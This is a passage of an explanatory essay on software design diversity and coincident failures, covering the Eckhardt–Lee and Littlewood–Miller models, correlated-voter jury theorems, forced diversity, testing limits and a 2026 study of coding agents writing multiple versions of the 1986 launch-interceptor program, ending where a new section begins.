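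A juror who errs with probability p is like a software version that fails with probability p. If three jurors err independently, their majority verdict is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that if 100,000 voters are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right with probability about 0.99999999987. They take this as a sign that something is wrong with the assumptions, since it would make large democracies practically infallible on yes-or-no questions.

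The main problem is the assumption of independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes can be statistically dependent even when voters don't influence one another. A secret ballot prevents such influence, but it doesn't remove causes that act on all the voters at once. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and doesn't let them talk to each other. The economists still read the same published figures and interpret them with the same theories. If the figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the economists will make the same mistake. Weather that gives people headaches could also make their errors coincide.

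Dietrich and Spiekermann's solution relies on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that events that do not influence one another are independent once their common causes are held fixed. They hold fixed the entire "problem", meaning the right answer and all the evidence and circumstances that the voters share. Given the problem, the voters err independently, but their probability of being right differs from one problem to the next. This is Eckhardt and Lee's model with problems in place of inputs and 1 − θ as the probability of being right. Dietrich and Spiekermann came to it from the literature on voting and do not cite the software paper.

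In one example, half of all problems are easy, and each voter gets them right with probability 0.99. On the other half, the probability is 0.49. A single voter is right 74% of the time, well above the 50% threshold in Condorcet's theorem. But a very large group gets nearly all the easy problems right and nearly all the difficult ones wrong, so its majority is right only about half the time. By a rough calculation, the majority is right about 71% of the time with 101 voters and 51% of the time with 10,001.

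Dietrich and Spiekermann rule out such cases by requiring that voters' competence be above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by that amount. Eckhardt and Lee had imposed the same condition on θ. Under this condition, larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones, but they remain fallible. As a group grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the probability that the problem is easy, plus half the probability that competence on it is exactly one half. If 80% of problems are easy and the rest are difficult, the majority's accuracy will not exceed 80%, however many people vote.

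Assuming that voters are better than a coin toss on every problem would save Condorcet's conclusion, but this assumption is hard to defend, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Independence is plausible only if the description of the problem includes a great deal, such as the evidence, the witnesses and the state of current theory. But the more detailed the description, the more certain it is that some problems involve misleading evidence, and most voters will be wrong on those.

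Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, consider a courtroom where all jurors see the same evidence. Pivato (2017) explains in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* that however many people vote, they can't be more reliable than the few sources on which they all base their opinions. Programmers who work from one ambiguous specification face the same limit.

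Pivato also surveys the other main work on dependent votes. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1984 how sensitive Condorcet's theorem is to the independence assumption. Boland and colleagues studied juries with an opinion leader in 1989. Berg and Ladha modelled opinions that spread from voter to voter, and found that in one such model a group is still better than an individual but does not become infallible. In 1993 Ladha proved a jury theorem for voters who are statistically interchangeable. By Bruno de Finetti's theorem, such voters behave as if someone drew a probability of being right at random, corresponding to 1 − θ, and then let each of them vote independently with that probability.

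Ladha in 1992, and Pivato more generally, showed that a large group still converges on the right answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. Covariance measures how far two votes tend to be right or wrong together. It can become small in a large society where most people are only distantly connected. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, every pair of versions has a covariance of Var(θ), the variance in difficulty across inputs, so adding versions doesn't lower the average. The condition therefore fails unless all inputs are equally hard.

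Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, shows that the jurors' competence and pairwise correlations do not determine how often the majority is right. He compares two ways of filling in the missing information. With one, positive correlation makes a competent jury less accurate, and adding jurors can reduce accuracy until the jury reaches a certain size. With the other, correlation may have no effect. The two columns of the table above differ for the same reason. They show the same rates for one version failing and for two failing together, but different rates for three failing together. Eckhardt and Lee had similar doubts about a 1980 reliability model, co-written by Avizienis, that represented the dependence between versions with a single correlation factor.

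### Averages and particular programs

Eckhardt and Lee's results are all averages over programs that somebody might have written, but an agency runs the particular programs it has. In the means-test example, each program either skips unpaid weeks or does not. With probability 0.09, two programs both skip them and fail together on all 1,000 hard claims in 100,000. Otherwise they never fail together. The average is therefore 90 joint failures, although no actual pair would have that number.

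The average of 216 wrong decisions for a vote of three is just as misleading, because the agency gets 1,000 decisions wrong with probability 0.216 and none wrong with probability 0.784. The two extra versions lower the risk of a mass error from 30% to 21.6%. That may be worth paying for, but an official who expected about 200 scattered mistakes would be badly surprised.

A particular pair can also do better than independence. If two versions each fail on some inputs but never on the same ones, they fail together less often than independent versions would. Eckhardt and Lee point out that such a pair does not contradict their theorem, just as two heads in two tosses do not prove that a coin is biased. Littlewood and colleagues give the exact formula for two known versions that fail with probabilities P₁ and P₂:

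P(both fail) = P₁P₂ + Cov,

where Cov is the covariance between their failures over the inputs that occur in use. It can be positive, zero or negative, and the 1986 experiment had pairs with positive and pairs with negative values. So nobody can argue from the model, or from independent development, that two versions with a failure rate of 10⁻³ make a system with a failure rate of 10⁻⁶. The developers have to test the system they have built.

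### Drawing versions from a population

Eckhardt and Lee treat a program as a random draw in order to ask how well a strategy works over many projects. This may seem artificial, since no one has a list of all the programs that might be written, and companies don't choose contractors by lot. Eckhardt and Lee concede that experiments will rarely use strict random samples.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example of five possible inputs and four possible programs, which teams write with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. None of the programs fails on one of the inputs. On the other four, θ, the probability that a team's program fails on a given input, ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. A single version fails with probability 0.0058, and two versions fail together with probability 0.0037, about 110 times what it would be if their failures were independent. If the teams worked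 differently, the four probabilities would change, and so would θ. Difficulty therefore depends on how people are trained and organised as well as on the input. For example, unpaid weeks will be harder for programmers who have worked on Connecticut's system than for those who have not.

The model also assumes that, on any given input, the two versions fail independently. Littlewood and colleagues regard this as an ideal that real projects may not reach. The formula p² + Var(θ) includes only the dependence that remains when the teams are perfectly separated, and anything that connects them can add to it.

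Testing is one such connection. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, analyse what happens when developers run the same tests on two versions and correct the faults they find. Suppose again that 30% of programs skip unpaid weeks, that a set of test claims has an even chance of exposing the fault, and that programmers always fix what the tests expose. After testing, a version fails on a hard claim with probability 0.15. If the two versions were tested on separately chosen sets, the probability that both fail is 0.15² = 0.0225. If they were tested on the same set, half the time it exposes the fault in any version that has it, and otherwise it exposes the fault in neither. The probability that both fail is then ½ × 0.3² = 0.045, twice as high.

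When two versions from the same population share a test set, the probability that both fail on an input x is the square of the average difficulty of x after testing, plus the variance of that difficulty across test sets. This general result has the same form as Eckhardt and Lee's, but applies to a single input. Knight and Leveson had avoided the dependence created by a shared test set by giving each program its own acceptance test.

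If tests take a lot of work to write but little to run, Popov and Littlewood would run both sets on both versions rather than a separate set on each. In the example, this brings the joint failure rate on hard claims back to 0.0225 and halves each version's failure rate to 0.075.

A clarification sent to every team may work like a shared test, since it corrects the same misunderstanding in all versions at once and can leave them more alike. A wrong clarification is worse, because every version that follows it will fail on the inputs it affects. The rules for keeping teams apart in the 1986 experiment and at UCLA did not prevent clarifications from influencing all the versions in this way.

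Eckhardt and Lee's remaining assumption is that all versions come from the same population, so an input that is hard for one team is equally hard for the others. A project manager can try to make this false by having the teams work in different ways.

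## Forced diversity

*Forced diversity* means requiring the versions to differ in method, language, data or specification, rather than only having their developers work separately. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to this case by giving each development approach its own difficulty function.

### Two difficulty functions

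Suppose one team works by method A and another by method B. A method here is the whole set of constraints that a manager puts on a team, such as a language, a testing routine or a choice of staff. Let θA(x) be the probability that a random program built by method A fails on input x, and θB(x) the same for method B. If the teams work separately, both programs fail on x with probability θA(x)θB(x). Averaging over inputs gives

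P(both fail) = E[θA(X)θB(X)] = pA·pB + Cov(θA, θB),

where pA and pB are the average failure rates of the two methods. The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easier. When both teams use the same method, the covariance becomes the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. Because a covariance can be negative, versions built by different methods can, in principle, fail together less often than independent versions would.

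In the invented means test, suppose method A uses programmers who have worked on benefits systems and method B uses programmers who have worked on payrolls. As before, 30% of method A's programs skip unpaid weeks and get 1% of claims wrong. With method B, 30% count one-off payments as wages and also get 1% wrong. Programs from each method get all other claims right, including those that are hard for the other method. A version built by either method then fails with probability 0.003. Two versions, one from each method, can fail together only on a claim with both unpaid weeks and one-off payments, and the probability that both fail on such a claim is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

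| Claims with both features | Joint failures per million claims | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.000009 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 0.000081 |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 0.000891 |

Independent versions would fail together on nine claims in a million. The mixed pair matches that figure if the two features occur together only as often as chance predicts. If irregular work tends to involve both features, the covariance is positive. The second method can still help in that case. In the third row, the mixed pair fails together one-tenth as often as two versions built by method A, which would fail together on 900 claims in a million.

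The average of (θA − θB)² can't be negative, so a mixed pair never fails together more often than the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair. *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software* (Salako, 2012) shows that if a manager has no reason, in a precisely defined sense, to prefer either method, forcing diversity is on average no worse than leaving it to chance. A mixed pair can still be worse than two versions built by the better method. Littlewood and colleagues explain that versions built by method B may fail mostly on different inputs from those built by method A, yet be so unreliable that they also fail often on A's hard inputs.

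These results apply to systems that need only one correct version, such as a reactor protection system in which either of two programs can order a shutdown. For such systems, Littlewood and Miller proved that spreading the versions evenly over the available methods is best, other things being equal. With five versions and three methods A, B and C, AABBC is better than AAABC.

They found no simple rule for a majority vote of three, where using more methods can even increase failures. Suppose there are three kinds of hard claim, each making up 1% of all claims. Each of three methods fails with probability 0.9 on two kinds and never on the third, and a different pair of methods is prone to fail on each kind. On average, a single version gets 1,800 of 100,000 claims wrong. A vote among three versions built by the same method gets 1,944 wrong, and a vote among three versions built by different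 methods gets 2,430 wrong, because on every hard claim two of the three versions will probably fail.

Experiments have shown negative covariance, but only in special circumstances. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from the 1986 experiment and a negative one from an experiment with deliberately inserted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. Bishop describes a more natural example from a follow-up to PODS, a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote a reactor protection program. Researchers switched individual faults on and measured how often pairs of them caused failures together. Some pairs never did, because one program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0.

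### What a project can vary

A difference between two teams reduces coincident failures only if it changes which inputs are hard for them. The easiest difference to arrange is using different people. In the 1986 experiment, pairs of one Virginia program and one Irvine program failed together about 30 times as often as independence would predict, according to *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014), which calls the use of two universities a very weak form of forced diversity. Students at both universities probably found the same radar points difficult. People are more likely to find different inputs hard if their experience concerns particular inputs, as with the benefits and payroll programmers. Littlewood and colleagues suggest giving the same role in two teams to people with expertise in different kinds of input, but they think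 this is practical only in some projects.

Changing the programming language affects how easily programmers make certain slips, but a programmer who misunderstands a rule will do so in any language. Bishop found that programs in strictly structured languages such as Ada tended to have fewer faults and programs in assembler the most, but the choice of language had little to do with how many faults the versions shared. In UCLA's six-language study, the shared faults came from illegible text and from a team's failure to act on a change to the specification.

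Popov and colleagues compared C and Pascal programs for a mathematical problem called Factovisors, leaving out those that failed on more than 1% of inputs. Both programs failed on at least one common input in 1.6% of pairs that mixed the languages, compared with 2.3% of pairs drawn without regard to language. But fewer of the Pascal programs were faulty, 10% compared with 21% of the C programs. Where both programs in a pair were faulty, 24% of the mixed pairs never failed on the same input, compared with 40% of pairs drawn without regard to language. Mixing languages seems to have helped by bringing in better programs, not by making their failures differ. This comparison is fragile, though, because only three Pascal programs were faulty.

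Using a different algorithm can change which inputs are hard. The programs in the 1986 experiment that compared cosines had trouble with angles near 0 and 180 degrees, whereas a program that compared sines would have trouble near 90 degrees. But some inputs, such as three points on a straight line, are hard for many algorithms.

Bishop describes another source of correlation that a new algorithm doesn't remove. Suppose the output should be "yes" if any of several conditions holds. A version that gets one condition wrong will still give the right output whenever another condition holds, so its mistake shows only on inputs where all the others are false. A mistake in a second version tends to show on the same inputs. If the correct output is "no" on only 1% of inputs, the versions will fail together about 100 times as often as independence predicts, even if the mistakes inside them occur independently.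 The 1986 launch program contains many rules of this kind, and Bishop reports that they could have made joint failures ten to a hundred times as common as under independence.

Specifications look like a more promising place to force diversity, because Bishop found that they were the main cause of shared faults in the early experiments. In an experiment with reactor shutdown software, the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. John Kelly and Avizienis tried three specifications, written in OBJ (a formal algebraic language), PDL (a semi-formal notation) and English. Avizienis writes that the three were "derived together". According to Knight and Leveson, one person wrote them all, so their independence was "syntactic only", and the experiment produced 21 related faults.

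An author who has misunderstood the task will express the same misunderstanding in all three notations. Changing the notation can still help with ambiguity, since Bishop found that relatively formal notations reduced the faults caused by vague or incomplete text. Separate authors might understand the task differently, but their specifications may then not be equivalent, in which case correct versions would disagree. Ramamoorthy and colleagues, whose work Knight and Leveson describe, checked mathematically that two independent formal specifications were consistent before anyone wrote a program. They used the second specification to find mistakes in the first rather than for voting.

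*Data diversity* changes a program's input rather than the program itself. Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, reports how he and Paul Ammann tried this with faults from the 1986 launch programs. If a check rejects the program's result, the system moves each radar point a tiny distance in a random direction and runs the same program again. Real radar readings are imprecise, so the altered points describe the object as well as the original ones do. Ammann and Knight assumed that the check is always correct.

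They tested seven faults. For four of them, a single retry removed practically all failures, even when the points moved by only 0.001 on axes running from −40 to 40. For the other three, the table shows the share of failures that remained when the points moved by 0.1.

| Fault | After one retry | After three retries |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | 26% | 3% |
| 9.1 | 39% | 7% |
| 6.2 | 87% | 75% |

Retries are not independent either. If each retry for fault 6.2 had failed independently with probability 0.87, three retries would have left 66% of the failures. The actual figure is higher because some inputs lie so deep in the region where the program fails that a small change rarely moves them out, and a failed retry suggests that the input is one of these.

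A similar effect can occur unplanned. Littlewood and colleagues cite records of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The second copy kept the system running through 82% of software failures, since many faults cause a failure only in a particular internal state, which the two copies did not reach at the same time. But data diversity cannot correct a misunderstood rule. Changing a worker's pay by a cent would not stop version B from skipping an unpaid week, and a benefits office has no right to treat recorded wages as approximate.

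With *functional diversity*, the versions get different information about the same event. Aircraft, for example, carry instruments that estimate speed or altitude by different physical principles, and one reactor channel could measure temperature while another measures pressure. This changes the task more than using a different programming language does, because the values that are difficult to handle in one measurement need not occur at the same time as those in the other. It also protects against a broken sensor. Littlewood and colleagues argue that functionally diverse channels need not fail independently when the cause is a design fault, contrary to what some engineers have concluded. Both programs still have to respond to the same emergency, and an unusual one may be hard for both teams.

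Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, report a general opinion that functional diversity is the most effective kind and that writing one version in C and the other in assembly language helps much less. The reasoning is that the dangerous mistakes arise early, in the requirements and the choice of algorithms, while developers already have good defences against coding slips. Littlewood and Strigini broadly agree but say that no statistical evidence exists for ranking the options.

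### Protection against a bad method

Forced diversity can be worthwhile even if both methods find the same inputs hard. Popov and colleagues at City University London showed this by considering the risk of building an unacceptable system, one that fails more often than a chosen limit. They assumed that the system works whenever at least one version is correct, and that the quality of each version is independent of the other's. In the worst case, the worse version fails on every input where the better one fails, so the pair fails as often as the better version alone. Even then, the pair is unacceptable only if both versions are.

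Let qA and qB be the probabilities that methods A and B produce an unacceptable version. With one version from each method, the worst-case risk is

qA·qB.

If the manager leaves the choice to the teams, and each independently picks method A with probability α, the worst-case risk is

(α·qA + (1 − α)·qB)².

Suppose method A produces an unacceptable version 2% of the time and method B 20% of the time, but nobody knows which method is the better one for this project. Forcing one of each gives a risk of 0.4%. If the teams choose by tossing a coin, the risk is 1.21%, and if both happen to choose method B, it is 4%. Forcing is never worse than the coin toss, whatever qA and qB are. Leaving the choice open gives a lower worst-case risk only if

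α > 1/(1 + √(qA/qB)),

which in this example means that teams must pick the better method more than 76% of the time. A manager who knew that method A was better could use it twice and reduce the worst-case risk to 0.04%.

The guarantee does not depend on the covariance between the difficulty functions. It protects against choosing a method that turns out badly, and the actual risk can be lower if the versions also fail on different inputs. But Popov and colleagues say that the assumption about quality holds only for a given set of requirements. If the requirements may be confusing, a poor version from one team makes a poor version from the other more likely, and the true worst-case risk is higher than qA·qB. The result also does not carry over directly to a majority vote of three versions, which they say needs a more complex model.

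### An unknown covariance

The main objection to relying on forced diversity is that nobody knows the covariance before the versions exist. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky (1999), in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, consider how to find out whether writing one version in Ada and the other in C helps. Researchers would need failure data for many programs written in each language for the same job, broken down by kind of input. Developers may know which mistakes a language encourages, but not how often those mistakes will cause failures in use. An experiment could supply the data for one small program, but it would not show that the result holds for another. Even if two measures each help on their own, combining them may achieve no more than either does alone.

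Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky mention industrial uses of forced diversity such as a railway signalling system with channels in C and assembly language, and Airbus software that pairs a conventionally written version with one generated from a specialised specification language. The published failure data indicate that such products are very reliable, but not whether they would have been less reliable without the forced differences.

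The objection rules out multiplying two versions' failure rates on the grounds that the versions use different methods. It is a weaker argument against using different methods at all, since a manager can take a precaution without knowing exactly how much it helps. Littlewood and Strigini recommend separating the teams first, then adopting every difference that is cheap, plausible and free of obvious side effects. If the budget can't cover them all, they would give priority to the parts of development most likely to cause common failures.

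## What diversity is worth without independence

Several versions can fail together far more often than they would by chance and still be much better than one, as happened in the 1986 experiment. Independence matters to an engineer who wants to calculate a system's reliability from the reliability of its parts. But an agency deciding whether to pay for more versions needs to know how often the vote will be wrong, compared with a single program or with whatever else the money could buy.

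### Three versions against one

The 27 programs can form 2,925 different groups of three. In their reply to critics, Knight and Leveson put the average failure rate at 0.0007 for a single version and 0.00004 for a majority vote of three, roughly an 18-fold improvement. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) gives more exact figures. On a million inputs, a single version failed 698 times on average and a vote of three 37 times, a nineteenfold improvement.

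If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have done far better still. For three versions with failure rates p₁, p₂ and p₃, independence gives a wrong majority with probability

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.

The last term is negligible for programs this reliable, so the average over all groups of three is three times the average product of two versions' failure rates. The 27 published rates add up to 0.018855, and their squares add up to 0.000104. Squaring the sum multiplies every rate by every rate, including itself, so subtracting the squares leaves the 27 × 26 products of two different versions. The predicted failure rate is

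3 × (0.018855² − 0.000104) / (27 × 26) ≈ 0.000001,

or about one wrong majority in a million inputs. (The simpler formula 3p² − 2p³, with p = 0.0007 for every version, gives 0.0000015.) An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failures of an average vote by a factor of more than 30, but would still have been right to prefer three versions to one.

Part of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which caused half of all the failures. Without that program, the average falls from 698 failures to 354 for a single version but only from 37 to 32 for a vote of three, so the improvement from voting is elevenfold. The eight best programs failed on only six inputs between them, so any one of them would have beaten the average vote of three. Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

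In 2001, one group of researchers reported that all the controlled experiments they knew of had found groups of versions more reliable on average than single ones, but the gain varied widely. Bishop gives a fourfold improvement for the NASA programs and a thirteenfold one for a later flight-control experiment, or 58-fold if the voting system could also correct a version that had gone wrong. In John Kelly's experiment at UCLA, a single version failed on 27% of the test cases and a vote of three still failed on 20%. Independent failures would have lowered that only to 18%, which is 3p² − 2p³ when p is 27%.

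A much larger collection of programs comes from the Online Judge, a website that sets programming problems and marks the answers automatically. Van der Meulen and Revilla took their 36,123 programs for one problem from this site, and then analysed 89,402 programs for sixty problems. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, van der Meulen (2008) found that the probability of an undetected failure was on average about a hundred times lower for a pair of reliable programs than for one program. That is a large gain, but if two programs each fail on one input in 10,000, independent failures would give a gain of 10,000 times. Unreliable programs failed almost independently, but as programs got better, their remaining faults became more correlated.

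The programs also show why programmers' mistakes can vary so much and still coincide. The 8,069 wrong first attempts at one simple problem failed on 1,012 different sets of inputs between them, but only a few of these sets were shared by many programs. Mixing C, C++ and Pascal helped little, even though Pascal programmers hardly ever made the loop mistakes that were frequent in C and C++.

Most of the programmers were between 18 and 25, the programs were small, and people could resubmit until the website accepted their answer. Van der Meulen also studied only pairs. His figures are therefore better evidence that a second program catches many failures than that a vote among three programs would work as well in a government office.

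### One good version

In 1997 the software engineer Les Hatton argued that several versions of ordinary quality give better reliability than a single version that gets all the effort. According to *Design Diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), he reasoned that voting in the 1986 experiment arguably improved reliability more than state-of-the-art development usually does over ordinary development. Hatton also expected the advantage of voting to grow as versions improved. It would certainly grow if versions failed independently, and he thought some experimental results suggested the same for versions that did not.

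To check this, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini removed the worst of the 1986 programs one at a time to simulate a better development process. The improvement from voting fell from 19-fold to 7-fold after they removed four programs, then rose unevenly to 92-fold after fifteen. This broadly supports Hatton. The NASA experiment, which tested programs under six combinations of sensor failures, shows the opposite trend.

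| Failures per million inputs, one version | Failures per million inputs, vote of three | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 times |
| 6,387 | 100 | 64 times |
| 472 | 140 | 3.4 times |
| 83 | 17 | 4.9 times |
| 73 | 17 | 4.3 times |
| 38 | 18 | 2.1 times |

Voting helped least under the conditions in which the single versions were most reliable. The two sets of data undermine any general rule that diversity becomes more worthwhile as programming improves. Littlewood and colleagues accept that neither experiment was designed to test such a rule, and removing programs after seeing their failures is not the same as writing better ones.

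Diversity also costs money, because each version needs its own programmers and somebody has to coordinate the teams. The teams can share one specification, and comparing their outputs can make testing cheaper, but the same money might buy a better single version. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) cites a 2001 article by Lui Sha, who compared spending a fixed budget on one reliable program with spending it on three that vote, and almost always preferred the single program.

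The best reply to Sha is that effort spent on one program brings diminishing returns. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and colleagues describe a large set of IBM problem reports in which a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. A second version may then achieve more than another round of tests on the first. Deciding between these arguments would take experiments that spend the same budget on each approach. In 1990, Knight and Leveson knew of only one university experiment that had tried to compare N-version programming with the alternatives. It seems sensible to test a poorly tested program more before paying for a second version.

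### Airbus and Boeing

Airbus uses diverse software in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340 families, although the certification of these aircraft did not rely on it. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777. Both companies used more than one kind of processor. Littlewood and colleagues, citing a 1998 paper by Yeh, report that Boeing rejected diverse software because it would restrict communication between software engineers and system engineers, which is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

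The same concern applies to a benefits office. A programmer who can ask the agency's lawyer about unpaid weeks may never write the fault in version B. If every question has to go in writing through a coordinator, some programmers will guess instead. The coordinator may also struggle to keep up. Bishop reports an average of 150 questions per team in the NASA experiment, compared with 11 in a later one. But he also points out that several teams examine a specification more thoroughly than one, so they are more likely to notice gaps and contradictions.

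Bishop considers N-version programming viable where requirements are well established and functional diversity is impossible, as in railway signalling. On that view, Boeing's argument is stronger for benefit rules that change every year than for rules that have stayed the same for decades.

The operating record doesn't settle who was right. As of 2001, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no reported catastrophe caused by a software design fault in the safety-critical systems that used diverse versions. Versions had disagreed in service, and manufacturers said they had found some software faults, none of them dangerous. But versions can also disagree because of a passing hardware problem or a harmless difference between two correct programs. Nobody knows how the same systems would have performed with only one version, and each version is already so reliable that any difference might take decades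 to show.

Littlewood and colleagues compare diversity to insurance, because software quality varies greatly between projects and a company with a single version might get an unusually bad one. Even if all the versions turned out to be free of faults, that would not prove the extra ones were a waste.

### Disagreement as an alarm

The Airbus computers work in pairs, with one monitoring the other. If their results differ by more than a set amount, the pair shuts down and another pair, with a different mix of programs, takes over. This doesn't require determining which program is right. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper mentions a Swedish railway signalling system whose signals turned red when two programs gave different results.

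The international safety standard IEC 61508, as quoted by van der Meulen, bases the choice of how to combine the versions' outputs on whether the system has a safe state. A system that has one can require all versions to agree and go to the safe state if they don't. A system without one has to use a majority vote or some other way of choosing an answer.

An agency can gain more from noticing a mistake than from outvoting it. When 30% of programmers would skip unpaid weeks, a vote among three programs only lowers the risk of 1,000 wrong decisions from 30% to 21.6%. If the agency instead has two programs and a caseworker examines every disagreement, the mistake goes unnoticed only if both programmers made it, which has a probability of 9%. There is a 42% chance that only one programmer made it, in which case the caseworkers see repeated disagreements about workers with unpaid weeks and the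 agency can correct the program. An agency with three programs can lower the risk of missing the mistake to 2.7%, but only if it investigates whenever one program is outvoted instead of just recording the majority's answer.

Developers can also use disagreements between versions to find faults before a system goes into service, by running the versions on the same inputs and comparing the results. In a repeat of the PODS reactor project, researchers investigated every disagreement and found 31 of 33 faults. Researchers in two other experiments found only 18 of 27 and 123 of 270. Bishop thinks this was partly because they counted a fault as found only if a majority of versions outvoted the faulty one.

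But an alarm can also go off when nothing is wrong. Suppose a worker in the means test earned $1,569.23 over four weeks. One program keeps the exact weekly average and calculates a monthly income just below $1,700, so it accepts the claim. Another rounds the average to the nearest cent first, gets $1,700.01 and refuses it. If the specification doesn't say when to round, neither programmer has made a mistake. Railway signalling largely avoids this problem because it works with values such as "on" and "off".

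A red signal is a good default because stopped trains don't collide and their passengers lose only time. Debt recovery has a default that is almost as good. If two programs disagree about whether someone owes money, the agency can wait for a caseworker to decide before it sends a demand, and the person loses nothing in the meantime. If the programs disagree about whether to stop someone's benefit, the agency can keep paying until a caseworker decides.

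New claims are harder to handle. If the agency withholds payment while it investigates, someone who qualifies may miss the rent. If it pays provisionally, someone who does not qualify may later face a debt, unless the agency agrees not to recover the money. Some decisions have no safe default. When two programs disagree about whether a child is in danger at home, leaving the child there and removing the child can both do serious harm. The alarm can then only bring the case to a person quickly, which requires enough staff to deal with the disagreements.

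### What testing can prove

If a reliability target is modest, testing can give a regulator evidence that a system meets it before anyone uses the system. If a system fails with probability p each time it has to act, the chance that it works correctly n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 10⁻³, the chance of 4,600 correct results in a row is about 1%. So if a system passes about 4,600 tests in a row, the regulator can be 99% confident that its failure rate is below 10⁻³. The same confidence in a rate below 10⁻⁴ takes ten times as many tests. Engineers completed a test of this kind for the software that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor.

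The tests have to be typical of real use, and someone has to know the right answer to each. If the system fails and the developers repair it, the cautious course is to start counting again, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

This method is impractical for flight-control software. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider a system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, more than a million years, before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

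Diversity does not reduce the testing needed to show that a system is highly reliable. If three versions failed independently, engineers could test each one until they were satisfied that it failed on no more than one input in a million, and conclude that a majority would be wrong on only about three inputs in a trillion. But they would first have to show that the versions do fail independently, or nearly so. The majority fails whenever two versions fail together, so joint failures have to be at least as rare as the failures allowed for the whole system. Measuring something that rare takes as long as testing the whole system.

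In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the versions were independent, they would fail together with a probability of around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, but the real figure is 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher. In a hundred years of testing there would be a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure, and the engineers might well conclude that the versions were independent. No feasible experiment can show that extremely reliable versions fail independently, although experiments like the one in 1986 can show that versions of modest reliability do not.

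Littlewood and colleagues suggest a different argument for systems that pair a complex main program with a backup so simple that it may contain no faults. If testing shows that the main program fails with a probability of 10⁻³, and experience suggests a probability of 10⁻⁴ that the backup contains any fault, the system fails with a probability of at most 10⁻⁷. This calculation also multiplies two probabilities, but it only assumes that failures of the main program are independent of whether the backup is faulty. That is easier to defend than independence between the failures of two imperfect programs, although the figure for the backup still rests on judgement. A later paper, *Reasoning about the Reliability*, derives a cautious upper limit on the failure probability of two-channel systems from estimates of just three quantities.

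A benefits agency doesn't need a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹, and it could test a whole system on 4,600 typical claims. But a low overall failure rate can hide a rule that is always wrong for a small group. If a program wrongly refused everyone in a group that made up one claim in 10,000, it would still have a 63% chance of passing all 4,600 tests. The agency could write tests for such groups only if it had thought of their circumstances. Running two programs on every real claim would include cases nobody had thought to test, and any disagreement between the programs would draw attention to them.

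## Programs written by AI

Each extra version of a program used to require paying another team. Coding agents, which are language models with a tool that lets them create files, run programs and correct their own mistakes, have made extra versions cheap. This weakens the objection that design diversity costs too much, but the extra versions are of little use if they all fail on the same inputs. Two studies from the summer of 2026 measured how often that happens.

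### The 1986 task again

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Javier Ron, Benoit Baudry and Martin Monperrus gave 23 models Knight and Leveson's specification, word for word, along with fifteen sample inputs, their correct outputs, and a short instruction that suggested no algorithm. Each model used one of five coding tools, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and wrote one version in each of Python, Rust and Pascal.

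Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Twelve of the others never produced the required program, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong result. The researchers then ran the 48 accepted versions on a million random inputs and counted failures the same way Knight and Leveson did.

Twenty-seven of the agents' 48 programs never failed, compared with six of the students' 27 in 1986. The agents' programs failed on 387 inputs on average, and the students' on 698. But this comparison is biased in the agents' favor. The software researcher Derek Jones points out on his blog, The Shape of Code, that all 27 students eventually got a program through the acceptance test, whereas the agents had no chance to repair a rejected one. He adds that people also had lower failure rates in later experiments than in 1986.

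The agents' versions did not fail independently. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 that independence predicts. This ratio is misleadingly low beside the tenfold excess of 1986, partly because one very poor program failed on 10,469 inputs. Its chance overlaps with the other versions account for about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. The count of 429 also gives the same weight to an input on which eighteen versions fail as to one on which two fail.

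### The wrong circle

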